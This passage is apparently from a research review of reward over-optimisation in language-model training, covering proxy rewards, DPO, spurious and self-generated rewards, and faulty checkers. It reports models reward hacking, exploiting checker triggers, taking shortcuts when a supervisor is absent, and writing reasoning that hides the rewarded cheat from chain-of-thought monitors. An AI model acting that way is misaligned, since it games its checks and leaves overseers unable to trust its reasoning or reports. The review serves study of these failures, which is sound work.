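Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved, and they mainly attribute the decline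 to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that reward errors depend on the kind of text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which errors do the most harm. (They are not the group that searched for gibberish.) They start from the exponential reweighting formula of the previous section and suppose that the proxy gets the overall spread of scores right but ranks some answers backwards. The result depends heavily on where the backwards part is. Say that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the average quality of a policy's answers is also its chance of beating a random answer from the reference model. Their formula then gives:

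| Proxy | Win rate at 0 nats | At 0.57 nats | At 2.0 nats | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the best half of answers backwards | 50% | 63% | 55% | 50% |
| Ranks the worst half of answers backwards | 50% | Still rising | 95% | 100% |

Both proxies misrank half of all answers. Only the first produces over-optimisation, because training soon eliminates the bad answers that the second misranks. The model is crude, since it assumes equally good answers always get equal proxy scores, but it explains why a reward model's average accuracy can poorly predict the results of training.

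Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base using rubrics as the reward. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, such as whether an answer about a patient's symptoms names the right diagnosis. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged true quality, while a smaller model checked each answer against the criteria. When training ran longer than usual on medical and financial questions, the quality of models trained on the simplest rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The decline appeared both in GPT-4.1's preferences and in scores on separate professional benchmarks, so it was not just a quirk of the judge.

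The simplest rubrics agreed with the judge on 66% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40% of pairs of stronger ones. The 40% is partly due to ties, which count as errors and occur easily between good answers because both can meet every criterion. Rubrics refined by comparing several excellent answers agreed with the judge on 48–49% of the stronger pairs, and the decline started much later with them. Errors in ranking the best answers are therefore a likely cause of the decline, though the refined rubrics also agreed with the judge slightly more often on the weaker pairs.

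### What over-optimised answers look like

These curves don't show what is wrong with the text. The best-known samples come from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers trained a range of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

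The printed samples come from a policy about 250 nats from the reference model. One summary, of a post about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight printed summaries follow much the same template. Each has the triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought" and the word "dumbass", and most end by begging for help. Over about 50 tokens, 250 nats is 5 nats per token, so the policy typically makes each token it writes around 150 times as probable as the reference model does. By comparison, best-of-n with 60,000 samples moves a whole answer only 10 nats from the reference model.

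This is only partly text breakdown. The spelling and grammar are broken, but Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The summaries are also consistent, with nearly the same sentence for a roommate dispute and a gymnastics hobby. The policy seems to have learned to fit any story into a set of phrases that score well.

Some of the reward models' mistakes suggest where such phrases come from. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end about two-thirds of the time. The over-optimised policy trained against an earlier reward model of that size, so its begging probably has a similar origin. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in 42% of cases.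 It also scored a post's first three sentences higher in shuffled order than in the correct order about a quarter of the time, and the smaller model did so about a third of the time. Both models penalised disorder on average, but not reliably.

Gao and colleagues show milder samples, all answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy reward model, which had only 12 million parameters, selected from increasingly large sets of answers generated by the same model.

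| Answers to choose from | The proxy's choice | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The least coherent answer is the one sampled without any selection. The tornado answer is wrong but grammatical. The gold model scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so the supposed true reward is itself wrong on this question. One riddle is weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues note that individual questions don't follow the average curve closely. Still, the two sets of samples suggest that optimizing a faulty reward slightly produces wrong answers in readable English, and that the English becomes incoherent only after a much larger departure from the reference model.

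### Training directly on preferences

Some methods skip the reward model altogether. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which starts by rearranging the previous section's formula for the best policy to give the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Only the difference between two rewards matters for predicting which answer people prefer, so the $Z$ terms cancel:

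$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the recorded choices. It uses no separate proxy that the policy could exploit, and the policy writes no new answers during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation in models trained with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. Policies with a weak penalty for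 moving away from the reference model often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model and mildest with IPO. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues explain this by arguing that the training data leaves the policy underdetermined. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equally often, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. The DPO formula is satisfied as long as the first two answers stay equally probable. A policy that gives them 50% each fits perfectly, but so does one that gives them 1% each and gives the other 98% to the third answer, which nobody rated. In a toy problem with a small network, they found that all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

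In a language model, the unrated answers include every kind of nonsense, so this could cause the model's text to break down. But the argument gives no reason to expect nonsense rather than other unrated text, and the experiments on real language models measure win rates and length, not readability.

### A true score that the program computes exactly

In a game, the program itself can compute the true score. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, for language models that read the grid as text. Some of the games have an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the observed reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden score comes from doing laps. As in CoastRunners, the player can collect points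 without racing, in this case by stepping back and forth over one tile. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward penalises a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalises it.

They trained four Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both measures. The two larger models ended up at about:

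| Game and model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |

Completing laps in Boat Race would have earned a hidden score of about 50. Çağatan and Zhao write that training can lower hidden performance, but these models started with hidden scores near the minimum, so the main effect here is that the hidden score lags behind the observed one. The models found the easy points immediately and then stopped exploring. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and finer-grained credit for individual steps did not help.

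These failures are coherent in the sense used earlier, because a model that moves back and forth between two tiles does so very reliably. Incoherent output did appear in one variation, where Çağatan and Zhao added an entropy bonus. This is an extra reward for spreading probability over many possible next tokens, which should encourage exploration. A small bonus changed almost nothing, but one ten times larger caused the models to write incoherent text, which the proxy reward penalized with wildly varying, large negative values.

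Another game, Island Navigation, is almost a control because its observed reward and hidden score are the same. Most of the models still learned to walk into the water. Drowning ends the game and avoids the penalty for each extra step, so it earned more reward than wandering without finding the goal. A policy can therefore settle on behavior that looks senseless even when the reward is sound.

### Readability, repetition and human judgement

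Çağatan and Zhao mention "incoherent or undesirable outputs" in their introduction as a known result of training against a learned reward model. The experiments themselves give much better evidence for "undesirable" than for "incoherent". Their main results are scores, and few of them measured the text in any other way:

| Experiment | Judge of true quality | Evidence about the text itself |
|---|---|---|
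| Stiennon and colleagues | Human raters | Coherence ratings for the finished models; samples from the over-optimised one |
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Sample answers to a riddle |
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 | Length |
| Zhang and colleagues (rubrics) | GPT-4.1 and professional benchmarks | None beyond these scores |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter reward model | None; all answers come from the reference model |
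| Çağatan and Zhao | The game's hidden score | A remark on incoherent output under the entropy bonus |

The human ratings suggest that normal levels of training don't make output incoherent. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate how easy each summary was to read on its own, and the final reinforcement learning models scored better than models trained only on examples. Their reward model was far from perfect, so an imperfect reward can improve readability if training stops early enough.

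Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, comes closer to the measurement needed here by tracking repetition and diversity alongside the learned reward and the scores of two outside AI judges in a small training pipeline. He compared answers between successive checkpoints. Under aggressive reinforcement learning, 14.5% of these comparisons showed reward hacking, and in 3 of 12 settings, checkpoint averages missed hacking that individual answers revealed. These headline figures are based on rewards and judge scores, so they don't show whether repetition also rose. They do suggest that averages can hide occasional bad answers, including any rare cases where the text breaks down.

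Also, few gold-model experiments have used models that write long reasoning before they answer. None of those covered here scores the reasoning separately from the answer, so they can't detect a mismatch between the two. They don't test for self-contradiction or brittleness either. Wang and colleagues judge in their survey that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse and more often like output that only appears good. That seems right for most of the evidence above, with the 2020 summaries as the main exception.

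A gold model is also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments leave out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. Real raters also disagree. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Aouad and colleagues added random label noise, which accounts for some of this disagreement but not for a preference that many raters share and would give up on reflection, such as a taste for confident answers.

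A gold model is still a reward model, and even highly ranked reward models can give gibberish high scores. If a policy drifted into strange text that the gold model scored highly, the gold curve would keep rising and the run would look successful. The only way to detect the breakdown in the text is to read the answers or to measure repetition and readability separately.

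## Experiments with random, mislabelled and self-generated rewards

With verifiable rewards, researchers can choose the errors by flipping a known share of the scores or putting wrong answers in the answer key. In most gold-model experiments, they instead measured the errors in a proxy reward. Choosing the errors lets them test how much error a reward can contain before the output gets worse, though the kind of error seems to matter more than the amount.

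### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Suppose the answer to a maths question is 63. A model writes 63 half the time, 36 a quarter of the time, and assorted other numbers otherwise. Each answer then earns the following average reward:

| Scoring | 63 | 36 | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of scores flipped at random | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% of scores flipped at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
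| 50% of scores flipped at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer key lists 36 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Random flips shrink the right answer's lead but don't reverse it until they pass 50%. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^-$, the lead is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how much noise in a checker's verdicts makes learning fail, using J, the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, the analysis predicts that noise slows learning when J is positive, prevents it when J is zero and causes collapse when J is negative.

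Random flips can still favour the wrong answers in a single batch. If each reward has a 40% chance of being flipped, the wrong answers in a group of eight right and eight wrong receive more total reward 14% of the time and tie another 14%. Over a hundred such groups, the right answers receive more practically every time. But the effect of the wrong entry in the answer key never averages out on its own question, because more samples make the push towards 36 more reliable.

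### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested extreme cases of reward error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and varied only the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points after 300 steps |
|---|---|
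| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the starting model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A coin-toss reward has a J of zero, so by the arithmetic above a model should learn nothing from it. In other model families it mostly didn't help. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the coin toss, which helped less reliably. The OLMo2 models improved much only when rewarded for correct answers, and both they and the Llama models usually stayed flat or got worse under the spurious rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition written after the model's training data ended. The other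 rewards changed its score there by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Why a coin toss can raise a test score

One explanation is that training amplified a behaviour the model already had. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although nothing ran the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28% for the rest. With coin-toss rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues mention reduced repetition as another behaviour that such training can bring out, so a meaningless reward might even make text less broken.

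But random rewards don't favour any habit, so something else must have pushed the model towards code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20% either way, a token at 0.9 can reach the lower limit but never the upper one, which would put its probability above 1. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and tokens that were already probable become more so. When the researchers removed clipping, the gain was no longer reliable, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

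*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, the spread of probability over next tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also found that the clipping bias was too small to carry a learning signal, and that some non-Qwen models made gains too, gains it attributed to the strength of the starting model.

A third explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

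The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised ones. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the original paper, puts the disputed starting score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From the higher score, coin-toss rewards added about 6 points and rewards for correct answers about 14, though the two starting scores come from different test set-ups. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original team reports a striking case of brittleness in which an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points before any reinforcement learning.

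*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more weight to the starting model and the prompt. It describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Random updates can apparently reinforce whatever behaviour the prompt elicits.

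Researchers have not settled on one mechanism, but in all of these explanations the model learns no mathematics from the reward itself. Training on purely random rewards does not necessarily make a model incoherent, since after hundreds of steps it can still write working that leads to right answers.

### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Most studies of partial error flip a set share of the scores. Gupta and Joshi collect several:

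| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors and 4.8% before training |
| Scores reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
| Scores reversed for up to 15% of whole groups of answers | Best score within 2 points of the error-free run |
| Scores reversed for 10% of individual answers | 3.0 to 4.7 points lost |
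| Random flips with a KL penalty, a fixed training length and no clipping | 0.2 to 30.7 points lost |

Flipping 10% of scores individually did more harm than flipping 15% in whole groups, and GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, correct scoring produces no update, and neither does reversing all 16 scores. Reversing just one score gives that wrong answer the maximum weight, about +3.9.

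Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that verifiable rewards are less robust than these results suggest. They found that at least 16.4% of the "wrong" labels used by Shao and colleagues were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labelled with wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

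Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The responses also became 5% to 24% shorter. When allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the starting model.

The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could match them easily. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, and entropy was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Random labels did more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's, depending on the benchmark. A random number rarely matches any of the model's answers, so most groups probably produced no update, and the occasional match got a very large weight.

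Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, which seems too strong. Their correction widens the gap between models trained on wrong and correct labels from 5 points to 9, but a model trained on wrong labels still does slightly better on its first attempt than the starting model. The correction doesn't affect the coin-toss result, which used no labels. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two views by treating randomly flipped labels and labels that follow the model's own errors as different kinds of noise.

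The same paper's test on database queries gives the best evidence that ordinary labelling errors matter. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a standard training set, then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the uncorrected version.

Noisy rewards can also harm a model's performance outside the task it is trained on. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 when it was trained on noisy maths rewards. Accuracy scores don't measure whether the text stayed readable.

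### Checkers that a model can learn to trigger

A checker's mistakes are much more dangerous when a feature of the answer triggers them. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over answering properly.

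In the same set of experiments, a model trained with a checker that rejected English answers learned to answer in Chinese. The reward directly reinforced this behaviour, although it looks like text breakdown.

Similar failures occur without a planted trigger. Some language models used as judges approve a response that contains only the opening of an argument. Gupta and Joshi report that after training against one such judge, 94% of a model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses.

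By contrast, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently hadn't learned to exploit the faulty tests. This fits the classification by Shang and colleagues, in which the harm from an error depends on whether training makes the answers it favours more likely.

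A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to its error rate during training. Empty responses might make up one in ten thousand outputs at the start, so a checker that wrongly accepts them would still look almost perfect on a sample of normal answers.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Some developers would like to train on questions with no known answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each question and rewarded those that agreed with the most common one. This worked surprisingly well at first. The model's score about doubled on all three training sets, and on two of them it roughly matched the peak accuracy reached by training on correct answers.

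Part of the reason is that a wrong label can still give mostly right rewards. Suppose that out of ten answers, three say 36, one gives the correct answer, 63, and the other six are all different and wrong. The vote picks 36, which is wrong, but those six answers still correctly get zero. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 37% of the voted labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

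On the third and hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the proxy reward and the KL divergence jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with a boxed 1 and a few stray tokens. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1. Another was "drained," followed by the boxed 1 and "Zac MemoryStream".

This is a very clear case of text breakdown, and the proxy reward was close to its maximum because a model that always writes 1 gives answers that always match. The training included a KL penalty, but with β at 0.001, a rise of 0.4 in the average reward offsets the penalty on as much as 400 nats of divergence.

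*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a simpler version for a single question, in which the probability of the most probable answer converges to 1 whether or not it is right. That alone would give each question its own fixed answer. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new questions favours a shortcut that works on all of them. When they trained on only 30 competition problems, the model settled on an answer to each one and its accuracy did not collapse. Training also stayed stable when the votes came from the unchanging starting model, so the collapse seems to require labels that change with the policy.

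Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, show two other forms of collapse. A model trained on majority votes correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave its final answer as 0. The agreement reward explains this mismatch between reasoning and answer well, because only the final answer counts in the vote. A second model, rewarded for low entropy, repeated text until it reached the length limit, which fits the reward because repeated text is predictable. Both rewards, and a third based on the model's confidence, led to collapse on two training sets. The affected models included Qwen and Llama.

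*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed during long training. Even that model stayed stable only with majority-vote rewards, and it collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own confidence. In a larger study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training eventually collapsed with every self-generated reward, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when such training works.

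### Growing confidence under a correct reward

Some of these symptoms can appear even when the checker grades every answer accurately. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5 models with a pass-or-fail reward and tracked entropy at key tokens, the 5–10% of tokens where the model is relatively uncertain and where training has noticeably changed its probabilities. Entropy at these tokens fell throughout training, but it fell faster in wrong solutions and ended lower than in right ones, so the trained models were more confident at key tokens when their solutions were wrong.

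Some of the difference may arise because the model solves the easier questions as training goes on, so the wrong solutions increasingly come from hard ones. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to blame confident errors on mislabelled data without a control run. The lower entropy that Zhu and Kang saw with wrong labels is better evidence that distortion has an effect, because they compared it with training on correct labels.

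### Dose and kind

Within one kind of error, more is usually worse, as the steady losses in Zhu and Kang's experiment show. Across kinds, the amount predicts little:

| Reward error | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Up in Qwen2.5-Math, mostly flat or down in Llama and OLMo2 | Existing habits become more common |
| Random flips below 50% | From almost no loss to collapse, depending on model and set-up | Rarely measured |
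| Wrong labels that follow the model's mistakes | Down by 1.5 to 9.8 points | Shorter responses |
| Wrong acceptances the model does not learn to trigger | Little change | Rarely measured |
| Wrong acceptances the model can trigger | Levels off or collapses | Stock phrases or empty responses |
| Agreement with the model's current majority answer | Up, then collapse | Stray tokens with one fixed answer, or an answer that contradicts the working |
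| The model's own confidence | Up, then collapse | Repetition |

The worst text came from rewards that a model could earn by giving the same response to every question, such as an empty response that the judge wrongly accepted or a boxed 1 that made the vote unanimous. With a wrong answer key, the model still has to give a different answer to each question, which probably explains why even 100% wrong labels made responses shorter and less accurate but not nonsensical.

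Collapse can also make a model more consistent: the one that always wrote 1 would have an error-incoherence of about zero.

The evidence comes mostly from small models doing mathematics. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

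## Experiments that reward the wrong behaviour on purpose

In the experiments so far, the worst text came from rewards that a model could earn by giving every question the same response. Researchers can also reward a wrong behaviour that still requires a sensible answer to each prompt, such as ignoring a word limit. Models trained this way mostly keep writing readable text, but their written reasoning may stop matching their answers, and cheating on one task may change how they behave on others.

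### Two models from the same start

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Yan and Hewitt, comes close to the comparison needed here because it changes only the reward. They trained two copies of each starting model on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the task and the other with a reward that contradicted it.

| Task | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
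| Answer within a word limit | Stay within the limit | Exceed the limit |
| Judge two answers, one from Gemini and one from Claude, that people liked equally | Score them equally | Give Gemini about 90% |
| Solve a programming problem with ten tests | Pass all ten | Pass at least one and fail at least one |

The starting models were gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, all with downloadable weights, and each experiment used three random seeds. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Both were −1 for any response that was badly formatted or reached the length limit, which would discourage endless loops.

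An answer counted as a hack if it scored higher on the wrong reward than on the true one. On average, the copies trained on the true reward hacked 5% of the time, and the copies trained on the wrong reward hacked 87% of the time.

The effect on the reasoning differed by task. In the word-limit task, answers could run to three times the limit even when the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written which answer. In programming, the reasoning of the two gpt-oss models shrank in some runs to phrases such as "Output code", but in others it still contained a draft of the solution. A separate AI model read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, to judge whether the model that wrote the reasoning was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks.

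Another test by Yan and Hewitt shows why the other 82% should not be counted as reasoning–answer mismatches. They gave the wrongly trained copies' reasoning to the starting model, which had never learned to hack, and let that model write the answer. The table gives hack rates averaged over the three models.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Trained on wrong reward | Starting model, given the wrongly trained copy's reasoning |
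|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 82% |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 30% |

The limits were the 90th percentile of the starting models' usual answer lengths, so 90% is a very high rate of exceeding them. The trained models' reasoning contained discussion of the limit but also a long list of topics to cover, and that plan was enough to make an untrained model write too much. Much of the inconsistency is therefore within the reasoning, between the limit and the plan.

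In the judging task, the reasoning often ended with the biased score, which the answer then repeated. The reasoning and answer agree in such cases, but the reason for the score is missing. The programming result is harder to interpret because the starting model sometimes replaced the reasoning it had been given with its own. A two-word phrase like "Output code" also contains too little information to contradict anything.

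The wrong reward clearly produced reasoning that left out what the training rewarded, but it produced fewer clear mismatches between reasoning and answer than readers might infer from the 18% figure.

Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the conflict between prompt and reward caused the reasoning to omit the rewarded behaviour. They repeated the word-limit training with the limit removed from the prompt, so that a long answer no longer broke an instruction. The models still exceeded the hidden limit in 89% of answers. To measure how much the reasoning revealed, the researchers multiplied the share of the wrongly trained copy's responses that the monitor flagged by the share of the correctly trained copy's responses that it did not flag. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. It rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed enough topics to make a long answer predictable, and fell for the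 other two models. The reasoning can therefore omit the rewarded behaviour without an explicit conflict, although omitting length is less surprising when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Rewards that check only the answer

Even a reward that marks every answer correctly will reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *FaithRL* (2026) also describes the opposite case, in which training discourages sound reasoning because it ends in a mistake, such as a miscalculated last step.

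The arithmetic of GRPO gives some idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a model writes sixteen responses to a maths problem:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 6 | 2 |
| Flawed reasoning | 2 | 6 |

Half the answers are right, so each right answer has a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. Two flawed derivations reach the right answer and get a boost they don't deserve. But the weights add up to +4 for sound reasoning and −4 for flawed reasoning, so the update still favours sound reasoning overall. The danger of rewarding flawed reasoning is greatest on tasks where a model can often get the right answer without reasoning well.

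*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures. It tracks accuracy and the share of responses in which the reasoning is both correct and consistent with the answer. When the reward was for accuracy alone, the reasoning often became less faithful during training.

The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) tests the connection by altering a model's reasoning and checking whether the change carries through to the answer. In the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small, the answer relatively often did not reflect a change of position in the reasoning. The findings suggest that reinforcement learning on answers can leave a "reasoning shell", where the answer is right but the reasoning is incoherent. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence than Yan and Hewitt's paired training, because finished models may differ in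 much more than their rewards. Some mismatches that *RFEval* counts as failures also help the user. In a "silent correction", the model makes a mistake in its reasoning, then gives the right answer without acknowledging the change.

Training a model on the wrong behaviour can also produce reasoning that closely agrees with its answers. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to favour one kind of choice, such as an immediate payoff over a larger one later. They then tested it with prompts listing principles that called for the opposite choice. Over ten rounds of training, the model increasingly ignored the principles and wrote reasoning to justify doing so. In one response, it played down the larger payoff by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

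The same thing happened in reverse when the researchers trained a model to prefer waiting and then asked it to take the money now. It also happened with choices between safe and risky options. A second AI model rated how far each piece of reasoning was an excuse for a foregone conclusion. One of the researchers also rated 50 of the examples, and the two scores were within one point on a five-point scale for 46 of them.

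The model's reasoning here supports its answer but conflicts with the instructions, which the model has to misread or play down. A program that compared the result of the reasoning with the answer would find nothing wrong. The main prompt also had the model give its own view before going through the principles, which invites this kind of rationalisation. When simply told to follow the principles, the model obeyed more often, and the rise in excuses was less smooth. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

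### Rewards for the reasoning as well

In the experiments with pictures, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports an attempt to reward consistent reasoning directly, by giving credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. Some training prompts contained a correct caption or a correct piece of reasoning, and a model could earn full reward by following it. The models came to rely on this shortcut and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

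*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a milder conflict. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on a balanced mixture of rewards for faithful reasoning and correct answers. The total reward rose more slowly than with the faithfulness reward alone, and the reward for correct answers stagnated. Their method seemed to make the reasoning more direct, but they measured this partly by counting phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", a crude measure that also counts useful corrections.

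The conflict is sharper when cheating raises the reward for the answer but mentioning it lowers the reward for the reasoning. The highest-scoring response then cheats without mentioning it in the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who studied when developers can safely reward reasoning and found that it can become obscure when its reward conflicts with the reward for the answer. Commercial developers have sometimes created this conflict by accident.

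Leaving the reasoning unscored may not avoid the problem entirely. Drori and colleagues (2025) argue that pressure on answers can obscure the reasoning because the same model writes both. If so, using one model for both can make the reasoning less clear as well as clearer.

Yan and Hewitt's own remedy doesn't score the reasoning at all. Instead, it gives the model a description of what the reward favours, and it works even when the developers don't know that the reward is wrong:

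1. Train the model once, and every ten steps save its answers to 50 held-out prompts along with their rewards.
2. Take the five prompts whose rewards varied most. Show the answers to another AI model and ask it for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
3. Add each guess to the starting model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Train again from the start. Include the guess in the prompt for half of the responses, but update the model as if the prompt had never contained it.

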